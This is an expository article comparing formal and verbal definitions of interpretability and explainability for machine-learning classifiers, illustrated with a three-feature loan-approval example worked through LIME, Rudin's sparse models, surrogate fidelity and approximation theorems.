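# Formal definitions of interpretability and explainability for machine-learning classifiers

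## Classifiers and what it has meant to explain them

In machine learning, a classifier is a function that assigns every possible input to one of a finite set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into spam and everything else, and a diagnostic program sorts scans into healthy and diseased. Many classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and even the engineers who train such a network often cannot tell why it put a particular input in a particular class. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the field that studies this problem. Its researchers have never agreed on what either of its two main terms, *explainability* and *interpretability*, means.

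Most definitions of interpretability and explainability are single sentences of ordinary English. Some researchers have wanted stricter, mathematical definitions that could be used to prove that a given object explains a given decision, or to prove how long a computer would need to find such an object. These formal definitions carry over much from the verbal ones, including some of the confusion.

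### The function and the steps behind it

A classifier κ is a function that takes a list of feature values and outputs a class. Each feature is a recorded fact about the case being classified. An instance is an input together with the class κ gives it. These definitions don't depend on how the function was produced. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023) distinguishes a predictor, which is just a mathematical function, from the learning algorithm that tunes it. The function doesn't change after training ends.

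Suppose a lender records three yes-or-no facts about each applicant. Let x1 = 1 if the applicant has a steady income, x2 = 1 if the applicant has low debt, and x3 = 1 if the applicant has a guarantor, meaning someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower cannot. The lender approves anyone who has both a steady income and low debt, and also anyone who has a guarantor. In symbols, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or":

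κ(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3

An output of 1 means approval and 0 means refusal. Three yes-or-no features allow eight different applicants.

| Steady income (x1) | Low debt (x2) | Guarantor (x3) | κ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | approve |
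| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |

The lender approves five of the eight and refuses three, including the applicant (1,0,0), who has a steady income, too much debt and no guarantor. This applicant wants to know the reason for the refusal.

The table is a complete record of the classifier's input-output behaviour. Such a record is practical only because the example is tiny; thirty yes-or-no features would need more than a billion rows. But the table doesn't show how the lender's computer arrives at each decision. It might evaluate the formula as written. It might run a scorecard that gives one point for a steady income, one for low debt and two for a guarantor, with approval at two points or more. Or it might store the table itself and look up the right row. For the applicant (1,0,0), the formula is false, the scorecard total is one point, and the lookup returns the fifth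 row. The result is a refusal each time, and the three programs also agree on the other seven applicants. They differ in their internal logic, the intermediate steps by which a classifier computes its output.

Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same distinction, using *behaviour* for a model's outputs and *functionality* for the calculations inside it. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use *functional* in the opposite sense. They seek a *functional* understanding of networks, which characterises a network's black-box behaviour without examining its inner workings.

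A definition of explanation that depends only on κ has to treat the formula, the scorecard and the lookup table alike. A definition that depends on the steps can treat them differently, but applying it requires inspecting the program.

### What there is to explain

The refused applicant wants the reasons for one refusal, while a regulator wants to know what the lender does with applications in general. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use *local* for knowing the reasons for a specific decision, and give a rejected loan application as an example. They use *global* for knowing what patterns are present overall, which they expect to matter most when the goal is scientific understanding or detecting bias.

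A local explanation for refusing the applicant (1,0,0) might be that the debt is too high and nobody has guaranteed the loan. A global explanation might be that the lender always approves an applicant with a guarantor, and otherwise requires both a steady income and low debt. The global explanation covers every applicant, but the local one may not explain another applicant's refusal. For example, the applicant (0,1,0) is refused despite having low debt.

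An explanation can be local or global whether it describes behaviour or internal logic. The points that the scorecard adds up for a single applicant are local and internal, while the eight-row table is global and purely behavioural. Mittelstadt tends to pair functionality with the general logic of a model and behaviour with single outputs. People often ask questions that fit this pairing, but other combinations are possible.

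Philosophers call what is to be explained the *explanandum* and what explains it the *explanans*. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review that draws on more than 250 social science publications, Miller (2017) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. "Why did the lender refuse me?" presupposes that the lender refused, which is the explanandum, and the answer is the explanans. Miller adds that people nearly always have a contrast in mind, an outcome they expected instead. With only two classes, the only other outcome is approval, but the applicant may be asking why the lender refused them and approved a neighbour on the same salary. If the neighbour's record is (1,1,0), a good answer need mention only the debt.

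The word *explanation* is also ambiguous between a thing and an activity. Miller distinguishes two processes, working out the causes of an event and conveying that knowledge to someone else, from one product, the statement that results from the first process. The formal definitions concern the product, which may be a set of features, a list of scores or a simpler model. Whether the applicant understands it is a separate question, and some philosophers have objected that the literature confuses producing an explanation with making someone understand. An explanation also differs from a justification. If the lender replies that people with high debts default more often, that is a reason to think the decision was good, but it may have nothing to do with how the program reached it.

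*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) also distinguishes the system that gives the explanation from the system, or aspect of a system, that needs explaining. Each has its own context, and the two contexts may differ. For example, a separate program that writes the lender's refusal letters would be an explaining system. If the scorecard program wrote the letters itself, that would be self-explainability.

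### The verbal definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim adapted Merriam-Webster's definition of "interpret" to define interpretability in machine learning. For them, it is the ability to explain something to a person or put it in "understandable terms". The definition leaves "explain" undefined. They conceded that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive", and hoped to approach one through experiments with people. The lender's rule clearly meets their definition of interpretability, since almost anyone can follow it when it is stated in a sentence. The scorecard and the lookup table meet it too, and the definition provides no way to rank the three. Doshi-Velez and Kim were well aware of this kind of gap, and complained that researchers would declare a whole class of models interpretable, such as decision rules, and then optimise within that class without a way to tell whether all its members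 were equally interpretable.

Miller defines interpretability as "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision", a wording credited to Biran and Cotton, who had surveyed explanation in machine learning. *Explain To Decide* (2023) instead quotes Biran and Cotton as saying that a system is interpretable if a human can understand its operations. The two definitions differ in scope, because a system's operations are all of its internal logic, while the cause of a decision is local. Miller's version also comes in degrees, while the other reads as yes or no.

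"The cause" is also ambiguous, because a decision can have more than one. Among formal accounts of causation, Miller recommends one by Halpern and Pearl. Roughly, an event caused an outcome if both happened, the outcome would not have happened had the event gone otherwise, and the event contains nothing irrelevant. By this account, the rejection of applicant (1,0,0) has two causes, the applicant's debt not being low and the lack of a guarantor, since the lender would have approved if either had been different. Losing the steady income would have changed nothing. Miller's survey suggests that a person would pick one cause, and might well do so out of habit or social expectation. That may be right as psychology, but the definition still doesn't specify which cause the observer must understand. Miller treats *explainability* as a synonym, so that term has the same problem.

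Another definition, which doesn't mention causes, is that interpretability is the degree to which a human can consistently predict the model's decisions. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) lists it next to Miller's and credits it to Kim and colleagues. By this definition, the lender's model would be fully interpretable to someone who had memorised the eight rows of the lender's table, even if they didn't know which of the three programs the lender runs.

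In *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020), a technical report for software testers, the standards bodies ISO and IEC define explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result" and interpretability as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works". Neither definition specifies whose understanding it refers to, though the lender's programmer and the refused applicant have very different levels of understanding of the same scorecard. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) instead defines explainability as a property of the system that enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for its behaviour. It also uses explainability as the umbrella term, because of "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field.

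Montavon and colleagues come closest to a definition that a mathematician could use. They define an interpretation as a mapping of an abstract concept, such as a class, into "a domain that the human can make sense of". Images and texts are such domains, since people can look at pictures and read words. The definition excludes the abstract vector spaces in which networks represent words, as well as lists of undocumented features. An explanation is the collection of features, within an understandable domain, "that have contributed for a given example to produce a decision". Their standard illustration is a heatmap that shows in red the pixels that most support the classification "boat".

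Their method for interpreting a class is to search for a prototype. One looks for the input x that makes the class as probable as possible, with a penalty on inputs far from zero:

maximise log p(class | x) − λ‖x‖²

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the class, ‖x‖ is the distance of x from zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For the lender's classifier, we can set p to 1 for the class that κ gives and 0 for the other, and work out the prototype by hand. Five applicants have p = 1 for approval, so only the penalty separates them, and (0,0,1) has the smallest penalty. The prototype of an approved borrower is then a person with no steady income, high debt and a guarantor. The lender would approve this person, but the prototype is a strange picture of the lender's policy because it leaves out the whole route to approval through income and debt. Montavon and colleagues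 warn that there may be no single prototype that fully represents a class, and they mention using several.

The definition of an explanation doesn't specify what *contributed* means. In one technique that Montavon and colleagues describe, a feature is relevant if it is present in the input and the model reacts to it. That technique uses gradients and the lender's features are yes or no, so it applies only loosely to the applicant (1,0,0). This applicant has a steady income, but changing that would make no difference. Low debt and a guarantor would each make a difference, but both are absent. By this standard, no feature contributed to the refusal. Sensitivity analysis, another technique from the same tutorial, considers only the model's reaction, so debt and the guarantor both count. (The tutorial cautions that sensitivity analysis shows what would make a picture more or less like a car,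 not what makes it a car.) The definition therefore allows two explanations of the same refusal, one of which contains no features.

Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, accept the definition of an interpretation but doubt that a collection of features explains anything on its own. They argue that it can do so only when combined with knowledge of the field and a particular goal, so an algorithm alone usually cannot provide explainability. The questions "Why this decision?" and "Why this decision here and a different one for a nearby case?" need different explanations even when the relevant features are the same.

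A last set of definitions came from a study of how researchers used the words. For *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) searched conference proceedings from 2007 to 2016 in neural computation, computational linguistics, computer vision and cognitive science for strings such as "explain", "interpret" and "compreh". Cognitive scientists used these words far more often than the other researchers did, and they used them when writing about participants, tasks and effects, while machine-learning researchers used them when writing about models and data. Simple word counts like these show little more than which words appear near each other. Doran and colleagues concluded from them that researchers sometimes wanted to probe a system's mechanism and sometimes to relate an output to a particular input, and they defined their terms to match.

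Doran and colleagues call a system *opaque* if its user cannot see how it maps inputs to outputs. It is *interpretable* if users can study and understand the mathematics of that mapping, as with a regression model whose weights they can compare. It is *comprehensible* if it emits symbols along with its output, such as words or pictures, from which users can work out a connection between input and output. If a lender publishes its formula, its system is interpretable. If it keeps the formula secret but prints "debt; no guarantor" on the refusal letter, the system is comprehensible but still opaque. Doran and colleagues compare a doctor, who gives patients the high-level indicators and gives colleagues the technical reasoning from symptoms to diagnosis. In their view, neither an interpretable nor a comprehensible system produces an explanation, because both leave the reasoning to users, who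 may reach different conclusions. They reserve *truly explainable* for a system that does this reasoning itself.

### The same two words, the other way round

Doran and colleagues were responding to the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, who had complained that papers used *interpretability* in a quasi-mathematical way although the term had no agreed meaning. Nearly a decade later, authors define *interpretability* and *explainability* carefully, but their definitions contradict each other.

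Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, define interpretability as the ability to understand or approximate a model's inner workings. They define explainability as the ability to map what one has interpreted onto existing knowledge of the field. Montavon and colleagues set the inner workings aside and used *interpretation* to mean putting something abstract into terms people can make sense of, which is closer to what the 2026 paper calls explainability.

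The difference between the two usages matters because they give opposite results for the same object. Suppose the lender publishes its formula, (x1 ∧ x2) ∨ x3, but refuses to reveal what x1, x2 and x3 stand for. Gambhir and colleagues hold that interpretability depends on a model's form and not on domain knowledge, so by their definition the formula is still interpretable, though not explainable. Montavon and colleagues treat undocumented features as a clear example of a domain that is not interpretable.

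Other authors draw different distinctions. Leblanc uses *interpretability* for a person's capacity to understand a predictor's decisions from the predictor alone, and *explainability* for methods that supply information from outside it. Leblanc also remarks that many papers use "interpretability" for such methods. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses *explainability* for explanation to ordinary people and *interpretability*, in its narrower sense, for explanation to theorists. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) defines an explanation as the information a system provides and an interpretation as the understanding somebody gains from it.

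| Work | Interpretability or interpretation | Explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | ability to explain or present in understandable terms to a human | no formal definition |
| Miller | degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision | explainability: same as interpretability; explanation: answer to a why-question |
| ISO/IEC, 2020 | level of understanding of how the technology works | level of understanding of how the system reached a given result |
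| Montavon and colleagues | mapping of an abstract concept into a domain people can make sense of | features that contributed to one decision |
| Doran and colleagues | users can study how inputs map mathematically to outputs | the system itself reasons its way to an explanation |
| *Interpretable to Whom?* | understanding that an agent gains | information that the system provides |
| Leblanc | capacity to understand the predictor from the predictor alone | methods that add information about the predictor |
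| *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* | explanation for theorists | explanation for ordinary people |
| Gambhir and colleagues | ability to understand or approximate inner workings | ability to map an interpretation onto domain knowledge |

The word *interpretability* on its own therefore carries almost no information. It needs the name of an author or of a definition beside it.

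### What a formal definition has to add

Doshi-Velez and Kim point to fairness and privacy as neighbouring fields where rigorous work flourished after researchers wrote down formal criteria. The verbal definitions of explanation offer little basis for such work. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that one large collection of these definitions is hard to use because the rationale behind them is mostly qualitative.

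The lender example makes it fairly easy to see what is missing. A formal definition needs to state what it is about, which might be the function κ, the program that computes κ, one decision, or a program together with a particular reader. "How the technology works" could refer to nearly any of these. The definition also needs a condition that somebody can check, by calculation or by experiment, without first having to settle what *understandable* or *contributed* means. Finally, it has to apply to particular cases. Given the refusal of (1,0,0) and a proposed set of features, the definition should determine whether that set explains the refusal.

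Mathematical notation does not guarantee that a definition can be applied. *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) argues that Montavon and colleagues have the direction of interpretation wrong, since people mostly begin with something concrete, like a text or an image, and end with something more abstract, which can be called its meaning. It instead defines interpretation as a function f_b from a set of inputs I_b to a set of meanings M_b, where b is a person or group. A piece of information i is interpretable by b if and only if i belongs to I_b. The object is clear and the condition looks exact, but nobody has a list of what belongs to I_b for an actual loan applicant. The only way to find out whether the refusal letter belongs to I_b is to see whether the applicant can make sense of it, which is the test the verbal definitions started with.

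*The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models* (2021) gives a checkable definition. System A understands system B on a sample x if their outputs on x differ by no more than a tolerance δ, and B is interpretable by A to the extent that this holds across samples. Let B be the lender's formula and A the lookup table. They agree on all eight applicants, so A understands B perfectly. Now let A be a program that approves everybody. It agrees with the lender on five of the eight applicants, so by this definition it understands the lender on those five. That is surely wrong, because its output does not depend on the application at all. When the systems' intermediate results are visible, the paper compares those too. This can distinguish programs that a comparison of outputs cannot. On (1,0,0), for example, the formula first combines income and debt and gets 0, while the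 scorecard first adds up its points and gets 1, but both then refuse the loan.

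## Interpretability as a simple model or a simple stand-in

Many researchers consider a model interpretable if it is small enough for a person to work through. The lender's formula is small enough for almost anyone to follow, but a network with millions of parameters is too large for anyone to follow by reading them one by one. When a model is too large, these researchers fit a small model that imitates it, called a surrogate, and offer the surrogate as the explanation.

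### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) divides transparency, the opposite of being a black box, into three properties. One is *simulatability*, which a model has if a person can use the input and the model's parameters to work through every calculation that leads to the output in reasonable time. The lender's scorecard easily meets this definition, because a person only has to add up a few points and check whether they reach two.

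*Decomposability* requires each input, parameter and calculation in a model to have an intuitive explanation. In the scorecard, the two points for a guarantor show how much having one matters to the lender. Lipton warns that such readings are fragile. In a linear model, which adds up weighted features, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

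*Algorithmic transparency* concerns training. For a linear model, one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, but Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Such a guarantee is useful to an engineer who has to retrain the model, but the solution may still have ten thousand weights, too many for a person to follow.

Simulatability doesn't match the common division between interpretable linear models and decision trees and uninterpretable neural networks. A neural network with two units can compute the lender's decisions. The first unit outputs 1 if x1 + x2 is at least 2, and the second outputs 1, for approval, if x3 plus the first unit's output is at least 1. A person can simulate this network with two additions and two comparisons, while a linear model with 500 features may need 500 multiplications for a single output. Lipton concludes that no linear model, rule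 system or tree is interpretable just because of its type, and that large ones can be less transparent than a compact network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) likewise says that linear models are no longer very interpretable once they have hundreds of features and complex interaction terms. Linear models can also lose decomposability, because they often need heavily engineered features to perform as well as a deep network.

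Simulatability can mean two things for a decision tree. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each answer leads either to another question or to a leaf, which holds a class. A full tree of depth 20 has about a million leaves, but each decision takes only 20 questions, so a person could simulate any decision without being able to take in the whole tree. Lipton therefore suggests two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and the other on the work needed to compute one output. "Reasonable time" is also subjective. Lipton thinks that human limits confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude, but that range is still wide, since ten rules and ten thousand rules are only three orders of magnitude apart.

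### Simplicity as a number

In practice, researchers replace "reasonable" with a count, such as the depth of a tree, the number of rules in a list, or the number of non-zero weights in a linear model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by Lipton's three senses, and keeps ordinary decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. Interpretability for linear models "often comes down to sparsity", meaning few non-zero weights, according to *The Price of Interpretability* (2019).

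Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, builds the count into training. The training algorithm searches a family of models, such as trees or rule lists, for the model f that achieves the following:

minimise (share of training cases that f misclassifies) + λ × size(f)

The number λ is the penalty for each rule or leaf in the model. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds another rule or leaf only when this lowers the error by at least one percentage point.

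Suppose the lender's eight possible applicants are the training cases, and size is the number of leaves. The smallest tree that makes no mistakes tests guarantor first, then income, then debt. It has four leaves, so its objective value is 4λ. A tree that tests only guarantor has two leaves and misclassifies one applicant, (1,1,0), so its value is 1/8 + 2λ. The exact tree has the lowest value when λ is below 1/16, the guarantor tree when λ is between 1/16 and 1/4, and a single leaf that approves everybody when λ is above 1/4. The data don't determine λ, so whoever sets it decides how many errors to accept in exchange for a smaller tree.

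*Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) describes a version of this objective for scorecards, called the supersparse linear integer model. It penalizes each non-zero weight, adds a further penalty for large weights, and allows only integer weights. Its inventors, Ustun and Rudin, reported fitting one to 1,922 cases in under ten minutes.

These counts describe a particular program rather than the function κ it computes. The lender's policy needs eight rows as a lookup table, four leaves as a tree, three non-zero weights as a scorecard and two rules as a rule list ("if there is a guarantor, approve; otherwise, if income is steady and debt is low, approve; otherwise refuse"). Programs that behave identically can therefore differ in size. But leaves and weights have no common unit, so the counts don't determine whether the tree is simpler than the scorecard.

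*Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) objects to treating computational simplicity as interpretability, because a spurious linear model can be as simple as one built on important attributes. For example, a model that approves every applicant with an even application number uses one feature, while the lender's scorecard uses three. Rudin considers sparsity useful for structured data, citing the old finding that people can handle about seven items at once, but holds that each domain needs its own definition of interpretability.

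### Surrogates and the LIME objective

The size condition carries over to models that fail it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME leaves the original model alone and fits a small surrogate to its behaviour around one instance x. The explanation ξ(x) is the surrogate g that solves

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

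where "argmin" means the g that makes the sum in brackets as small as possible. The original model is f, and its output is either the probability of a given class or a plain 0 or 1. G is a family of models that one can readily show to a user, such as linear models, trees or rule lists. The function πₓ(z) gives the proximity of another input z to x. L measures how unfaithful g is to f, counting nearby inputs most heavily. Finally, Ω(g) is the complexity of g, for which Ribeiro and colleagues suggest the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights. The first term favours a surrogate that copies f closely near x, and the second favours one that a person can read.

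Ribeiro and colleagues mostly used linear surrogates. Their algorithm makes variants of the instance by switching parts of it off at random, for example by deleting words from a text, and runs f on each variant. It then fits g to the results, with

L = Σ πₓ(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²  and  πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z′ is a list of 0s and 1s showing which parts of the instance remain in z, D is a distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The complexity term Ω is zero for explanations with up to K features and infinite for those with more. With 5,000 variants, a laptop took less than three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees and about ten minutes to explain one by a large image network.

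The general objective also works with rules, which are easier to check by hand. Let G contain every rule about the lender's three features, and let L be the total weight of the applicants on whom g and κ disagree. The refused applicant (1,0,0) has weight 1, and each feature on which another applicant differs from (1,0,0) halves that applicant's weight.

| Features allowed (K) | Best surrogate | Wrong on | L |
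|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approve only if there is a guarantor | (1,1,0) | 1/2 |
| 2 | approve if debt is low or there is a guarantor | (0,1,0) | 1/4 |
| 3 | κ itself | nobody | 0 |

The one-feature surrogate agrees with κ on seven of the eight applicants, and it correctly returns a refusal for (1,0,0). It is wrong only on (1,1,0), whom the lender approves. Paying off the debt would turn (1,0,0) into (1,1,0), but an applicant who reads the surrogate will conclude that paying it off is pointless.

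Its fidelity, or agreement with the original, also depends on which applicants one considers. It is 7/8 over all applicants, 3/4 among the refused applicant and the three who differ from them in one feature, and perfect among applicants with a guarantor. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) studies how fidelity depends on the region of evaluation and on the perturbations, the altered inputs used for fitting. It also distinguishes fidelity from stability, which is whether the explanation stays the same when one repeats or modifies the procedure. Perturbations matter even in the lender's case, because switching a feature off can only turn a 1 into a 0. From (1,0,0), this yields just one new applicant, (0,0,0), whom the lender also refuses. A linear surrogate for approval fitted to those two refusals would give every feature a weight of zero. To vary debt and the guarantor, one has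 to recode the features so that "off" means "different from this applicant".

A surrogate with high fidelity can also lose the accuracy that justifies using a complex model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to neural networks trained on regression tasks. Some surrogates matched their network closely but lost its accuracy gains over simpler models, and several did worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

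### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

Rudin thinks surrogates are the wrong response to a black box, at least where the stakes are high. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes. A surrogate that was completely faithful to what the original computes would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. Any other surrogate is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other tenth, and the person reading it can't tell whether their case is one of those.

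Rudin adds that a surrogate can match a model's outputs without computing them in the same way. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race can predict the scores well even if COMPAS doesn't use race. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

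Rudin proposes using a small model from the start instead. A search for the best rule list on data from Broward County, Florida, produced three rules about age, sex and prior offences that were about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that she has not yet found a high-stakes problem that needs a complete black box. The evidence is good for tables of meaningful features like the lender's, but weaker for images, where she grants that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define.

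The argument about perfect fidelity has a gap, because two models can compute the same function with different programs. Suppose the lender runs the lookup table and somebody discovers the formula. The formula is a perfectly faithful surrogate, and a much shorter one if the table also has 27 irrelevant columns. Rudin would say that the lender should now switch to the formula, which seems right. But the formula was already an accurate account of which applicants got loans, though it didn't describe how the program looked them up. Rudin's argument establishes only that a small surrogate must be wrong somewhere if no small model computes the same function.

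Even then, the surrogate's errors may be harmless. This is the best reply to Rudin, and Sullivan (2024) develops it in *SIDEs* from the philosophy of science. Physicists explain the behaviour of gases with the ideal gas law, which treats particles as if they never interacted. Real particles do interact, but at low pressure and high temperature this makes almost no difference to the relation between pressure, volume and temperature. The law is a good idealisation because it distorts only what makes no difference. Sullivan argues that a surrogate should meet the same standard, and her proposed tests include *map* and *elimination*. A surrogate passes *map* if it gives the same output as the original for every input. It passes *elimination* if the original's decision stays the same after one removes the features that the surrogate treats as irrelevant.

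Both lender surrogates fail *map*, since each is wrong on one applicant in eight. Only one of them passes *elimination* for the applicant (1,0,0), if removing a feature means letting it take any value. Under the guarantor rule, income and debt are irrelevant to this applicant's refusal, but the lender would have approved the applicant with a steady income and low debt, so the rule fails. Under the rule "low debt or a guarantor", only income is irrelevant. The lender would still have refused the applicant without a steady income, so this rule passes. The guarantor rule also passes for the applicant (0,0,1), because the lender approves everyone with a guarantor. Two surrogates with the same overall fidelity of 7/8 can therefore differ in whether they mislead a given applicant, and the same surrogate can mislead one applicant but not another.

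Sullivan's reply does not justify the methods in current use. She cites a comparison in which the most faithful method only approached 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower. She also cites attacks that kept both LIME and SHAP, a method that scores features, from identifying the most important feature. She knew of no experiment that tests elimination directly. Rudin is therefore right that high fidelity is not enough reason to rely on a surrogate, but wrong to infer from imperfect fidelity alone that a surrogate explains nothing.

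*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) offers a different reply for scientific uses. It argues that any trained model, interpretable or not, only approximates the phenomenon scientists study. A surrogate adds a second approximation but can still suggest hypotheses for researchers to test empirically. That may justify using a surrogate in biology, but it is little help to the refused applicant, who is asking about the lender's program and has no way to test hypotheses about it.

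### When a small tree can come close

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, study mathematically how closely a small model can imitate a large one, a question Rudin's dilemma leaves open. They consider a classifier c with two classes and a base class H of simple yes-or-no tests, such as "is debt low?". The surrogates are decision trees whose questions all come from H. A tree's error is the probability that it disagrees with c on an input drawn from a distribution P, and its size is its depth.

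They call c *approximable* by H if, for every distribution P and every error ε > 0, some finite tree has error at most ε. The tree may be as deep as necessary. They call c *interpretable* by H if there is also a function r(ε) such that, for each P, some tree of depth at most r(ε) has error at most ε whenever ε is below a threshold. The threshold may depend on P. If one function r works for every P and every ε, c is *uniformly interpretable*.

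Their theorem requires H to have finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs the tests in H can sort into two groups in every possible way. For every such H and every c, exactly one of these holds:

1. c is not approximable by H.
2. c is approximable but not interpretable by H.
3. c is uniformly interpretable by H at constant depth: a single number d, which depends only on c and H, is enough for every distribution and every ε.

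If the VC dimension is infinite, the third case becomes uniform interpretability at a depth that grows at most logarithmically as ε shrinks. Bressan and colleagues don't know whether a constant depth would also suffice.

To illustrate the cases, let c be "the point lies inside the disk" for some disk in the plane. If H contains only vertical lines, no tree can separate two points when one is directly above the other, so c is not approximable. If H contains lines at any angle, trees can approximate c to any accuracy, but they need more lines as the distribution concentrates around the disk's edge, and no bound on depth holds for all distributions. If no inputs fall in a thin ring just outside the disk, a polygon around the disk fits within the ring, and a tree of fixed depth can use the polygon's sides to classify every input correctly.

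Surprisingly, nothing lies between the second case and the third, so there are no intermediate cases in which the required depth grows slowly or quickly with accuracy. The proof depends on whether trees of some fixed depth can always beat random guessing by a fixed margin, whatever the distribution. If they can, a majority vote among a fixed number of such trees classifies every input in any finite sample correctly, and stacking those trees gives a single tree of fixed depth that does the same. A large enough sample then extends the result to the whole distribution. If they can't, there is a hard distribution for every depth, and a suitable mixture of these distributions rules out any proposed bound.

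The lender's classifier belongs to the third case, with d = 3. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable tree exists. The tree may differ for each distribution and each ε, and Bressan and colleagues leave aside how much data or computing time finding one would take. The definitions also make no reference to a human reader, so c counts as uniformly interpretable whether the constant d is 3 or 3,000.

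### Trees over single pixels

The constant d can be too large to guarantee a simple tree. For example, H could contain the test "is this pixel white?" for each pixel of a 28-by-28 black-and-white image. A tree that checks all 784 pixels can reproduce any classifier of such images exactly, so every such classifier, including the largest neural network, is uniformly interpretable by H with d at most 784. The full tree would have 2⁷⁸⁴ leaves, a number with 237 digits.

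Requiring a small d, the obvious repair, does not guarantee that people can understand a tree's decisions. Suppose a tree of depth 3 recognises handwritten sevens quite well. It first checks pixel 406, then pixel 211 or 212, then one more. It has at most seven questions and eight leaves, so a child could simulate it. By depth or number of leaves, it is as simple as a three-question tree about income, debt and guarantors. But learning that pixels 406 and 211 are white and pixel 95 is black does not explain why the picture counts as a seven. The tree is simulatable but not decomposable, because its inputs mean nothing individually. Montavon and colleagues counted images among the domains that people can make sense of, but that applies to whole images rather than individual pixels.

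Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by separating the features that the model uses from those that the explanation uses. For images, LIME's surrogates work on super-pixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that are each either present or greyed out. A patch may show an ear or a wheel. But no list of patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the tint is everywhere. Measures of size also don't reflect the improvement from pixels to patches, because a tree with three questions has the same depth in either case. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that interpretability depends on the audience. They expected machine-learning practitioners to cope with small Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of probabilistic dependence, and lay people to prefer a few weighted features.

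## Definitions that depend on the person using the model

Some researchers include the user in the definition of interpretability, so that a model is interpretable only for a particular person. They do this because counting a model's rules or weights gives the same number for every user, even though a loan officer who adds up points every day can easily follow a lender's scorecard and an applicant who can keep only one condition in mind cannot.

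### Interpretability as a reduction in error

Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Framework to Characterize Interpretability of Procedures*, represent the user by a target model M. It belongs to a hypothesis class H, meaning a family of functions such as all linear models, and it has an expected error e(M) on some task. A procedure then gives the target model information, which turns it into M′. The procedure is δ-interpretable if M′ still belongs to H and

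e(M′) ≤ δ · e(M)

If δ is 0.5, the information has at least halved the error. A longer version by Dhurandhar, Iyengar and colleagues (2017), *TIP*, compares the procedure to a teacher and the target model to a student. The student's parent tests the student before and after the lesson, and judges the teacher by the change. If the student gets worse, δ is above 1 and the teacher was "interpretable but bad". H has to stay the same because this particular student must be able to use the information. A linear model, for example, can use information about its weights but not about how two features interact.

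Suppose the student is a loan applicant who predicts the lender's decisions with rules that use at most one feature, and starts with "approve anyone with a steady income". This rule is wrong on (0,0,1), (0,1,1) and (1,0,0), so its error is 3/8. If a procedure leads the applicant to use the guarantor instead, the only mistake left is on (1,1,0). The error falls to 1/8 and δ is 1/3, the best possible result for this applicant. An applicant who can use weighted sums could learn the whole scorecard and reach a δ of 0.

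But δ also depends on the rule the student starts with. If the one-feature applicant had started with "refuse everybody", which is wrong on five applicants, the same advice would have given a δ of 1/5. The applicant ends up with the same rule either way, so the teacher scores better when the student starts with a worse rule.

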